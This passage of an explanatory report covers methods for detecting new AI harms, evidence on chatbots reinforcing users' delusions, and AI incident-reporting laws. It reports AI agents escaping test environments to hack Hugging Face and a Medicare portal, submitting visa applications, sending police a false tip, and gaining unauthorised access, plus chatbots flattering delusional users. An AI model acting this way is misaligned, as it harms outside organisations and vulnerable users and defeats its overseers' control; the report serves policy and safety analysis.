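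Language models can add claims that the original source doesn't make, so a count of harms based on machine-written reports can include the models' mistakes. Researchers at a Danish university searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have had bad effects. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the study does not document a direct causal link. But the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in its incident monitor, states that chatbot use has "directly led to worsening mental health conditions".

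A group of reports is ready for a name when at least three come from unconnected people, nothing in several existing lists fits the group, and two readers sorting a mixed batch agree with a kappa of about 0.6 or more. These thresholds are a matter of judgement. Under them, Morrin and colleagues' category of delusions would need a tighter definition before anyone used it for counting.

The name given to a possible new harm should not imply more than the reports show. Newspapers call these cases "AI psychosis", which sounds like a diagnosis with a known cause. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses "AI delusions" instead, because delusions are a symptom, while psychosis is a broader condition that can include hallucinations and disordered thought. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses "AI-associated psychosis", which describes a link without asserting a cause.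 "Chatbot-associated delusions" would combine both precautions and, though clumsy, wouldn't need changing if chatbots turned out not to be the cause.

### Testing whether one group is hit harder

Once a harm is defined, an analyst can ask whether some people suffer it more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs only the reports and the make-up of the exposed population. The test divides a group's share of the reports by its *reference share*, the group's share of the people exposed, to get the *overrepresentation ratio*.

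Suppose 10,000 of a system's 100,000 users speak a minority language, and 70 of the 400 reports come from them. These speakers make up 10% of users (their reference share) and 17.5% of reports, so their overrepresentation ratio is 17.5 / 10 = 1.75.

The minority may be harmed more often, or its members may just complain more readily. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues define the *report-to-incidence ratio* as the number of reports divided by the number of harmful events. It can differ from the reporting rate because it includes mistaken reports. The two explanations then multiply:

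overrepresentation ratio = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ average report-to-incidence ratio)

Relative risk here means the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. Suppose the test shows that the overrepresentation ratio is at least β, and the analyst is confident that the group files at most *b* times as many reports per harmful event as the average. Then the true relative risk is at least β/*b*. For example, if the group files at most 25% more reports per harmful event than average, a true overrepresentation ratio of 1.75 means that its rate of harm is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

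Reports arrive one at a time, and an analyst wants to raise the alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But an ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data, so repeated checks make false alarms more likely, as they did for the monitor of Reddit posts. Applying a 5% test at twenty evenly spaced points as reports come in gives about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm, and watching many groups raises that chance further.

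Dai and colleagues' *sequential Z-test* allows for both. After *t* reports, the analyst flags a group if its number of reports exceeds this threshold:

threshold = *t*β*m* + *C* × √(2.07 × *t* × ln(*k* × (2 + log₂*t*)² ÷ α))

Here *m* is the group's reference share, *k* is the number of groups, and α is the acceptable chance of ever wrongly flagging any group. The first term is the number of reports expected if the group were overrepresented by exactly β. The second allows for chance, however many times the reports are checked. In the quicker, *asymptotic* version, *C* is √(β*m*(1 − β*m*)), and the guarantee is approximate until there are many reports. For an exact guarantee, *C* is ½.

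The table shows the asymptotic version for a group that accounts for 10% of users and a steady 17.5% of reports, with ten groups monitored and α set to 0.1.

| Reports in total | Reports from the group | Threshold with β = 1 | Threshold with β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 35 | 38.5 | 45.3 |
| 400 | 70 | 66.4 | 79.1 |
| 1,000 | 175 | 142.2 | 171.5 |

With β = 1, the group crosses the threshold after about 307 reports. A single planned test of the same ten groups would have needed about 87, so checking after every report requires many more reports. Allowing for 25% over-reporting (β = 1.25) raises the number from 307 to about 865. With *C* = ½, the group needs about 880 reports at β = 1 and 2,000 at β = 1.25.

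If the 25% limit on over-reporting is right, crossing the threshold at β = 1.25 shows only that the group's relative risk is above 1. To show that it is at least 1.4, the analyst would have to test at β = 1.75. A group with 17.5% of the reports would normally never cross that threshold, however many reports came in.

Dai and colleagues also describe a version that works like a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether each new report will come from the group, at odds that would be fair if the group were overrepresented by exactly β. If the group is no more overrepresented than that, the gambler has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching $100. With ten groups, each with its own gambler, flagging any group whose gambler reaches $100 keeps the chance of any false alarm at 10% or less.

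### The vaccine test

To see how fast the tests work on real data, Dai and colleagues replayed American reports of myocarditis (heart inflammation) after COVID-19 vaccination in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 overlapping groups by age and sex. In every version, men aged 18 to 29 were the first group flagged. The table shows how many reports this took and the date in 2021 when it happened.

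| Version of the test | β = 2 | β = 2.5 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic Z-test | 34 (22 February) | 49 (10 March) | 70 (30 March) |
| Exact Z-test | 69 (28 March) | 74 (31 March) | 111 (20 April) |
| Betting test | 61 (23 March) | 69 (28 March) | 80 (5 April) |

These small numbers were enough to pass such a strict test because the imbalance was so large. But young men are also more prone to myocarditis without a vaccine, so the result doesn't show by itself how much of the excess the vaccine caused. The dates also assume that somebody was already watching for myocarditis. Dai and colleagues suggest that doctors' case reports early in 2021 could have prompted someone to do so. Without such a prompt, an analyst would have had to watch thousands of possible side effects at once.

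### When the assumptions fail

The test requires knowing how many people were exposed. For the vaccine, Dai and colleagues took vaccination rates by age and by sex from a government survey and multiplied them to estimate the rate for each combination. Nobody has such figures for an offline chatbot on shared phones. For a system that harms people who never use it, even deciding whom to count as exposed is hard.

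The test also works only if reporting rates don't differ too much between groups, and this assumption is probably least realistic in poor places. If villagers report a much smaller share of harmful events than city users do, the test may never flag villagers, even when they are harmed more often.

Differences in reporting can also lead the test to flag the wrong group, as Dai and colleagues' second experiment shows. They simulated complaints from people refused mortgages, looking for groups in which applicants with healthy finances were refused unusually often. In one simulation, the applicants with the worst finances were the most likely to complain. With β = 1.6, the asymptotic test raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but refusals of applicants with healthy finances were only 5% more common than average in the groups it flagged. The betting test needed 1,688 reports, and these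 refusals were 71% more common than average in the groups it flagged.

The analyst must also choose the harm before looking at the reports used in the test. People usually discover a new harm by noticing a cluster of reports, and testing for that harm on the same reports would almost guarantee a positive result. If the analyst notices the pattern in the first 100 reports, the test has to start with report 101. The analyst can raise β later, so it makes sense to start with a low value.

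Even if all the assumptions hold, a small community needs many more reports to cross the threshold. A group with 1% of the users and 1.75% of the reports would cross the asymptotic threshold at β = 1 only after about 3,600 reports, compared with 307 for the group with 10% of the users. Few helplines in a small country will receive that many reports about one system.

### A method from drug safety

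Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, so they compare its reports with those for other drugs. The *proportional reporting ratio* is the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular side effect, divided by the same share for all other drugs.

The method also works for AI systems. Suppose a health line has received 60 complaints about one chatbot, 12 of which (20%) describe a wrong dose, and 600 complaints about other chatbots, 30 of which (5%) do. The ratio of the two percentages is 4. A common rule of thumb in drug safety is to treat a pattern as a signal if there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4, which means that chance alone would produce such a difference less than about 5% of the time. This pattern meets all three conditions, with a chi-squared statistic of about 21, so the chatbot is worth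 investigating.

This calculation doesn't require the number of users. A low reporting rate also cancels out, as long as it is equally low for every kind of harm. That may hold for wrong doses and wrong opening hours, but shame stops people from reporting sexual images much more than billing errors. An unrelated surge in complaints can also lower the ratio. If the chatbot has an outage and 500 people complain about it, wrong doses drop from 20% of the chatbot's complaints to about 2%, and the signal disappears. Analysts should recalculate without the largest category of complaints.

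With only a dozen reports, neither method is much use, and investigators will learn more by examining each case.

### Moving from a pattern to a cause

Investigators of drugs and diseases have long used a set of questions to judge cause, and most of them carry over to AI systems.

| Question | What supports a causal link | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the harm follow the use? | Symptoms began after heavy use | Early symptoms led to the heavy use |
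| Is there a plausible pathway? | Logs or tests show the system doing something that could cause the harm | A convincing story exists for almost anything |
| Does the harm stop when the system is withdrawn, and return with it? | Both happen, and nothing else changed | Treatment began on the same day |
| Do similar non-users suffer it less? | They do, after allowing for age and health | Users and non-users differed from the start |
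| Could something else explain it? | Investigators looked for other causes and found none | One of the "other causes" is a result of using the system |

Reports of delusions linked to chatbots are a good case for trying out these questions, because clinicians published a lot of evidence in 2025 and 2026 and it supports different conclusions.

### What the chatbot might have done

A chatbot may only provide the subject of a delusion that would have occurred anyway, as radio and television have done. It may strengthen a delusion that has already begun, or it may trigger one in somebody who would otherwise have stayed well.

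Bergson, Vassall and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026). They searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at a medical centre in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. In 28 patients with a psychotic disorder, chatbot use seemed to have made the psychosis worse. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them, become the focus of the delusions in six, and brought on symptoms in three who had previously been healthy. The remaining patient fitted none of these categories.

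The 28 patients are 0.013% of the total. Bergson and colleagues call this a prevalence estimate and say it converges with OpenAI's figures on psychosis and mania (0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages). The match means little, because their figure counts patients over three years, while OpenAI's count users in a week and messages. The 28 are better read as a minimum, since a note could mention a chatbot only if someone had brought it up.

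### Timing

The most persuasive single case is a Danish student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) reports that he began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and then for personal advice. Over eight weeks he became manic and convinced that he could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He was hospitalized and recovered, and seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

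Such a case could still be a coincidence, because psychosis and mania often first appear at about his age. Roughly 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. Morrin and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million, so about 225,000 of them would develop one each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some of these people would have been talking to it for hours a day.

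In other patients, the illness clearly came before the heavy chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He started spending most evenings with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and begun treatment. The chatbot could have interfered with his recovery, but his heavy use of it can't have started his illness.

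The dates of the cases as a group are limited evidence that particular chatbot changes contributed to the harm. Of the 86 accounts in Morrin and colleagues' collection that gave a month, most put the start of the harm between April and September 2025. This fits the timing of the sycophantic GPT-4o update and a new memory feature, both released in April 2025, but the reporting form opened in August 2025, and people tend to report recent events. Bergson and colleagues found that 24 of their 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but about 57% of the study period also fell after that release, and both chatbot use and doctors' awareness were growing.

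### A plausible pathway

The evidence that chatbots can reinforce delusions is strong. In a test described by Psychiatric News, researchers sent 79 messages that a person with psychosis might write, and 79 neutral ones of similar length, to three versions of ChatGPT. Two clinicians rated the replies. For the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for the psychotic messages as for the neutral ones. For GPT-5 Auto, a newer paid version, they were about nine times as high.

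*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modelled how users and chatbots influence each other over a conversation. Each strengthened the other's false beliefs, but the strongest influence was the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier replies. Flattery may therefore not be the main mechanism, in which case making a chatbot less flattering would solve only part of the problem. Starting a new conversation might help, unless the chatbot remembers the old one.

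Reinforcement through dialogue is a new way for this harm to come about, although people have long had delusions about machines. A television, for example, doesn't answer its viewer's questions or build on what it said the day before.

### Stopping and starting again

OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update after only a few days, and no clinic was counting new cases of delusions by date, so the withdrawal couldn't serve as a natural experiment. Even with those counts, delusions that take weeks to develop and months to fade wouldn't have closely followed such a short change.

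Individual patients provide a weaker version of the same test. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old American medical professional who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. Her delusions disappeared in hospital and returned three months later, after she had resumed long conversations with the chatbot.

This would be strong evidence only if nothing else had changed. In hospital she had started an antipsychotic and stopped taking a stimulant for attention-deficit disorder. Before the relapse, her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had slept badly because of air travel. Any of these could explain the relapse. She also described the new version of ChatGPT as "much harder to manipulate", which is slight evidence against it having caused the second episode.

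Companies could run a much better test. They often release a new version to some users before others, so a regulator could ask them to compare signs of delusion in the two groups while only one group has the new version. If the companies chose the early users at random, the new version would be the only systematic difference between the groups.

### Comparing users with non-users

Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, gave 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 a questionnaire about early signs of psychosis. The simplest comparison, between those who had used generative AI and those who never had, showed no clear difference. Users scored 13.9 on average and non-users 13.1, a gap that chance could easily explain. Only 106 people had never used generative AI, so the study could have missed a moderate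 difference.

Among users, however, 22.0% of those with high scores used chatbots several times a day, compared with 9.9% of those with low scores. Heavy use may bring on symptoms, or people with symptoms may turn to chatbots for company and reassurance. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

Psychiatrists have looked for a rise in patients too. John Torous, who treats psychosis at a Boston hospital, expected a wave of new patients after reading the news, but it never came (Harvard Gazette, 2026). This is evidence against a very large effect, but it is little evidence against a small one. If a clinic normally sees 200 new patients a year, a 5% rise would bring that to 210, which is well within the usual variation. The same 5% rise among ChatGPT's users would mean about 11,000 extra cases a year.

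A better study would ask 300 newly diagnosed patients, and 300 similar people from the same area, how much they used chatbots in the months before the patients' first symptoms. That would usually be enough people to detect a difference if 22% of the patients and 13% of the comparison group were heavy users. Clinics in Nigeria or Pakistan could do this as well as those in Boston. The need there is greater, because only one of the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied came from Africa, and clinic records will miss many cases wherever families first take such an illness to a pastor or healer.

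### Other explanations

Many of the published cases involve a possible cause of psychosis other than the chatbot. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes a man who had been taking ketamine, a person with bipolar disorder, and a 41-year-old with an earlier drug-induced psychosis who was using hormones and barely sleeping. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) attributes the patient's illness to a substance, although the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

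Lack of sleep is harder to classify because it can bring on mania independently of a chatbot or be part of how the chatbot caused harm. If someone lost sleep because they were talking to a chatbot until four in the morning, subtracting the effect of the lost sleep would hide some of the harm. Investigators should therefore ask when the sleeplessness began and what the person was doing at night.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or even worsen psychosis. The review is right that neither claim is proven, but the claims are not equally uncertain.

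| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots sometimes affirm users' delusions | Conversation logs and tests with psychotic messages | Newer versions do it less | Established |
| This makes some people's illness worse | Patient records from Denmark and Tennessee, and a plausible pathway | No comparison with similar patients who didn't use chatbots | Probable |
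| Chatbots set off psychosis in people who would have stayed well | A few patients with no earlier illness | Coincidence would also produce such cases | Possible |
| Chatbots have noticeably raised the number of people with psychosis | None so far | No wave of patients in Boston | Doubtful, but a small rise could go unseen |

### Acting before the evidence is complete

More people may be hurt while investigators wait for proof. Morrin and colleagues' accounts include four deaths by suicide, and job losses in 17% of cases. But a false alarm also hurts people. Aarhus University reports that some patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. A frightening campaign could deprive patients of these possible benefits, or lead them to hide their chatbot use from their doctors.

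How sure a decision-maker needs to be that a fault is real depends on how much harm acting would cause and how much harm waiting would cause. Suppose that pausing the Hausa health chatbot for a week would seriously harm one person who goes without advice, and that leaving a real fault in place for that week would seriously harm nine people. A pause is worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real is above 1 in 9, or about 11%. Withdrawing the chatbot for a year would seriously harm about 52 people. If the developer can fix the fault in four weeks, withdrawal would prevent serious harm to only about 36 people, so it would be the wrong choice even if the fault were certain.

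Real figures are rarely this neat, but rough ones are enough to rank the possible responses by how much evidence each needs.

| Response | Enough evidence to justify it | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Check the original reports and ask for logs | One credible report of serious harm | A few days' work |
| Ask every new patient or caller about the system | Several similar reports from unconnected people | A minute or two per person |
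| Warn the people most at risk | A plausible pathway, and cases that clinicians have examined | Some people give up something useful |
| Change or pause a feature | A flagged group or a high reporting ratio, plus a pathway that testers can reproduce | Everyone loses the feature for a while |
| Withdraw the system | Good evidence of cause, harm that outweighs the benefits, and no quick fix | People lose a service they may depend on |

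A decision-maker can skip steps if people are dying, but should set a date for reviewing each measure. Otherwise a temporary pause can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

The evidence on chatbots and delusions already justifies the first three responses. Bergson and colleagues recommend that psychiatrists routinely ask patients about their AI use, which takes almost no effort and would produce better data. Østergaard, who led the Danish records study, argues that we know enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and warning those patients and their families seems right.

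There is also a good case for changing some features, such as how a chatbot behaves late in a very long conversation, because testers can reproduce the problem and check whether a change helps. Østergaard goes further, calling for central regulation instead of letting companies judge the safety of their own products. The evidence supports making companies test for this harm and publish the results for each version, but not withdrawing chatbots from everyone.

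## What reporting laws bring to light and what they leave out

A psychiatrist with two patients whose delusions involve a chatbot can't tell how many other people are affected, but the chatbot's developer may have the logs to find out. A reporting law can force the developer to share what it knows. However, each law covers only the harms it describes, and the time limit for reporting usually starts only when the developer notices one.

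### The main laws

The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One covers *high-risk* systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, policing or access to essential services, and AI in some regulated products. The other covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice are the most capable ones. In the United States, California and New York have passed laws for *frontier developers*, the companies that train the largest models.

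| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees the report | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The authority in the country where it happened, then the European Commission | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
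| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers | The same as in California | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state agency | Annual reports by the state |

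Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions behind these triggers. The EU's definition of a *serious incident* excludes near misses. It covers only incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

California's definition of a *critical safety incident* is much narrower. It covers stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a model) and loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way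 that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

*Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets a developer send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Before telling the authorities, the developer must not change the system in a way that could affect a later study of the cause. This helps investigators because a routine update can destroy the evidence.

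Article 55 doesn't specify how many days a developer has to report a serious incident, but a voluntary Code of Practice does. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines as 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm, including harm to mental health. The developer then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

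### What the 2026 amendment postponed

In July 2026 the EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and benefits, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The amendment did not change Article 73, so the duty to report has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. On a plain reading, nobody has to report anything under Article 73 until December 2027. The same problem affects Article 72, which requires developers to monitor how their high-risk systems perform after release. Deployers' duty to pass on reports of the serious incidents they see has also been postponed.

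High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Software that a welfare office bought in 2025 could therefore run for another five years before its developer has to report a serious incident.

The delay may help if authorities use it to prepare. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission had still not published its final guidance on Article 73 in July 2026, though it was due in August 2025. Only a few member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point.

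### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI notified the EU, but California officials concluded that the incident fell below their state's threshold, as the think tank GovAI recounts in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no escape of this kind had clearly met the California definition by the end of November.

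Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the hack in Europe. Nobody died, and the hack did not obviously cause any of the other harms in the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

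The notification did lead to more questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It asked both companies for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Anthropic's case involved a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. A regulator can ask such questions only about incidents it knows about, which is a good reason to set a low threshold for a first, short report.

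### Laws in other countries

A claim from May 2026 that no other jurisdiction mandates AI incident reporting was already wrong, because China has required some reports since 2023.

| Country | Must companies report AI incidents? |
|---|---|
| China | Yes, since 2023, for illegal content and misuse |
| Vietnam | Yes, since March 2026, for serious incidents |
| South Korea | Partly. Since January 2026, developers of the largest models have had to monitor safety incidents and submit the results of their safety work to the government, but not a report on each incident |
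| Japan | No. The government can investigate harmful cases and ask companies to cooperate |
| India | Only attacks on AI systems, under cybersecurity rules from 2022. Government guidelines from 2025 propose a national incident database |
| Brazil | Not yet. A bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 would require reports of serious incidents |

Companies that offer generative AI in China must stop illegal output or misuse, correct the problem and "promptly" inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Separate rules require deepfake services to remove and report harmful material and keep records. Chinese law also treats some political speech as illegal content, so these reports probably include speech the government wants removed as well as harm to people.

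### American federal measures since October 2026

No federal law in the United States clearly requires a company to report that its AI agent has escaped and hacked someone, but the White House has begun to demand such reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how this began after Anthropic disclosed that a model had left a practice exercise and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The new Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, said developers must disclose such incidents immediately. It then put a defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process.

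In mid-October three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A *control near miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, find the root cause and share what they learn with them.

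In December the White House said six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Their agreement follows from the voluntary accord that leading developers signed in September.

Unlike California's law, these measures cover near misses, but they are designed to detect agents that disobey. A chatbot that reinforces a user's delusion by doing what the user asks would not count, because it has taken no uninstructed action.

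### Four harms under four sets of rules

The table compares the AI rules described above by whether they would produce a report in four cases: software that wrongly ends someone's welfare benefit, a fake sexual image of a pupil, a chatbot that worsens a user's delusions until the user needs hospital treatment, and an agent that breaches a computer system in another country.

| Harm | EU | California and New York | China |
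|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful loss of a benefit | From December 2027, if it breaches fundamental rights: to the national authority within 15 days. As late as August 2030 for a public body's existing system | No | No |
| Fake sexual image of a pupil | Possibly, if one of the most capable models made it: to the AI Office within 15 days | No | Yes: to the internet regulator, without a fixed number of days |
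| Chatbot worsens a delusion | Probably, if it runs on one of the most capable models: to the AI Office within 15 days, or 10 if the user dies | No | Probably not, unless the answers were illegal |
| Agent breaches a foreign system | Disputed: to the AI Office within 5 days if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | Only if it meets the narrow definition above | Unclear |

In the welfare case, the developer has to recognise that the mistake broke a law protecting fundamental rights. This is a legal judgement, and officials in Australia's Robodebt scheme avoided making a similar one for years. Under the EU Act, a public body that builds its own system also counts as the developer, so a body like the Dutch tax authority would have to report itself. Robodebt's division by 26 probably would not count as AI, because the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their output.

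The EU relies mainly on a ban to deal with images like the pupil's. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer systems intended to make sexual images of people without their consent, or systems that foreseeably make them and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes private use, so criminal law has to deal with a classmate who made the picture at home. The rule on images made without consent also applies only to realistic pictures that expose intimate parts or depict sexual activity, so it would not cover a picture of a fully clothed woman in a stranger's arms.

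A much older law requires American online services to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. These reports reveal some AI-generated images, but the law is meant to help find offenders and victims, not to identify which AI system keeps producing the images.

Whether the developer must report the delusion case depends on how certain it has to be about the cause. Under the Code, reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report of a death, and the evidence that chatbots make some people's illness worse is probably enough for reasonable suspicion in a well-documented case. The number of cases is a bigger difficulty. OpenAI estimates that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of psychosis or mania, which is too many to report separately. The AI Office could instead require regular statistics on suspected cases by language, country and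 model version. This would also suit gradual harms with no single event to report.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Information Age*. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

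OpenAI therefore took about two months to notice the breach and one more to report it. If a 15-day deadline had applied from the day of discovery, Australia would have heard about two weeks sooner, but most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach.

In a similar case, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip in July. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The company would probably have met a 15-day deadline, but the police had the false tip for more than two months without an explanation. To shorten delays like this, a law has to require companies to keep records of what their agents do and check those records regularly.

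The other problem in the Medicare case was that no AI reporting law clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. California's reports go to a Californian office. Article 55 doesn't require the harm to have occurred in Europe, so the EU might have received a report, but the article doesn't oblige the developer to inform the harmed country.

Within the EU, reports can also go to a country other than the one where the harm happened. Ordinarily, a developer reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office instead receives reports about high-risk systems that it supervises, such as many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It must pass the information to the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. If an American company has its representative in Ireland and its system harms someone in Latvia,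 the AI Office must tell Ireland, but the amendment doesn't require it to tell Latvia.

The simplest remedy would be to require the developer to notify the affected country at the same time as its own regulator. Each government would also need to publish a contact address for AI incidents and have someone check it every day, so that a warning about a breach doesn't go to a general enquiries inbox.

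### The OECD's common reporting framework

Regulators in several countries can compare reports only if the reports contain similar information. The OECD's common framework is a voluntary template for such reports. OECD staff collected 88 possible criteria from existing databases and classification systems and reduced them to 29, which cover subjects such as the economic context, the people affected and the system's tasks, according to the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*. Seven of the 29 are mandatory, including a description of what happened, the type and severity of the harm, and the link between the AI system and the incident.

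The template could be most useful for recording victims whom other forms overlook. Sidhu and colleagues found that the Commission's draft form covers harm to users, while the OECD's can also record harm to other groups, such as children, businesses and trade unions. A regulator that counted only harmed users would miss victims of voice-cloning fraud and children flagged by a welfare model.

The two forms also treat causes differently. The Commission asks what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves the firm conclusion to the final report. The OECD asks from the start whether AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and offers categories such as overreliance, deliberate misuse and human error. The Commission's open questions are a better starting point for early detection, because a list of causes can lead people to file a new kind of harm under a familiar heading.

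The European Commission says it wants its reporting rules to align with the OECD's framework, but a common form will not make countries' numbers comparable by itself. If one country requires reports of near misses and another requires reports only of deaths, the first will seem far more dangerous. The common form also doesn't require anyone to share completed reports.

### Who should have to report?

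GovAI wants to extend what frontier developers must report to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases, and developers would have to preserve specified data. GovAI also proposes a trial of *safe harbours*, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. Hoefer explains that companies might otherwise hold back because a frank account of what engineers knew is as useful to a prosecutor or a claimant's lawyer as to a safety researcher.

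In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that more organisations should report incidents. They criticise the RAISE Act for choosing which models to cover by the money and computing power used to train them. They argue that an agent's risk depends more on how independently it acts, where people deploy it and which tools it can use. For example, a small model with access to a bank account can do more damage than a large one used only to write poems.

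Matias and Zhang also point out that developers can't see what happens to an open model after people download it. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads from one device to another. A frontier company's logs would contain no trace of such an attack. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from every organisation between the developer and the person affected.

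People usually object to wide reporting duties because of the work they create. Suppose that 10,000 deployers in a country each send five reports a year. If an official spends ten minutes on each, the 50,000 reports take about 8,300 hours, or roughly five full-time jobs. If every report instead leads to a two-day investigation, the country needs more than 400 investigators. Wide reporting is therefore practical only if most reports are short and officials reserve investigations for patterns and serious cases.

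A small deployer may also not know why a system failed, and a developer rarely knows what happened to the person affected, so a law can require each to report what it does know. For example, a clinic could report in a few lines that a chatbot advised a dangerous dose, what language it was using, and what happened as a result. The developer could then explain what the model did.

GovAI's proposals are more urgent for agents that break out of tests, because a few companies hold nearly all the evidence. But even a much stricter duty on those companies would do little about the welfare case or a pupil's image made with a small open model. To find new harms in everyday life, a law also needs to cover the offices, schools and businesses that use AI on other people. It would be reasonable to start with deployers whose systems make decisions about many people, regardless of how much computing power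 went into the model.

### What outsiders can do now

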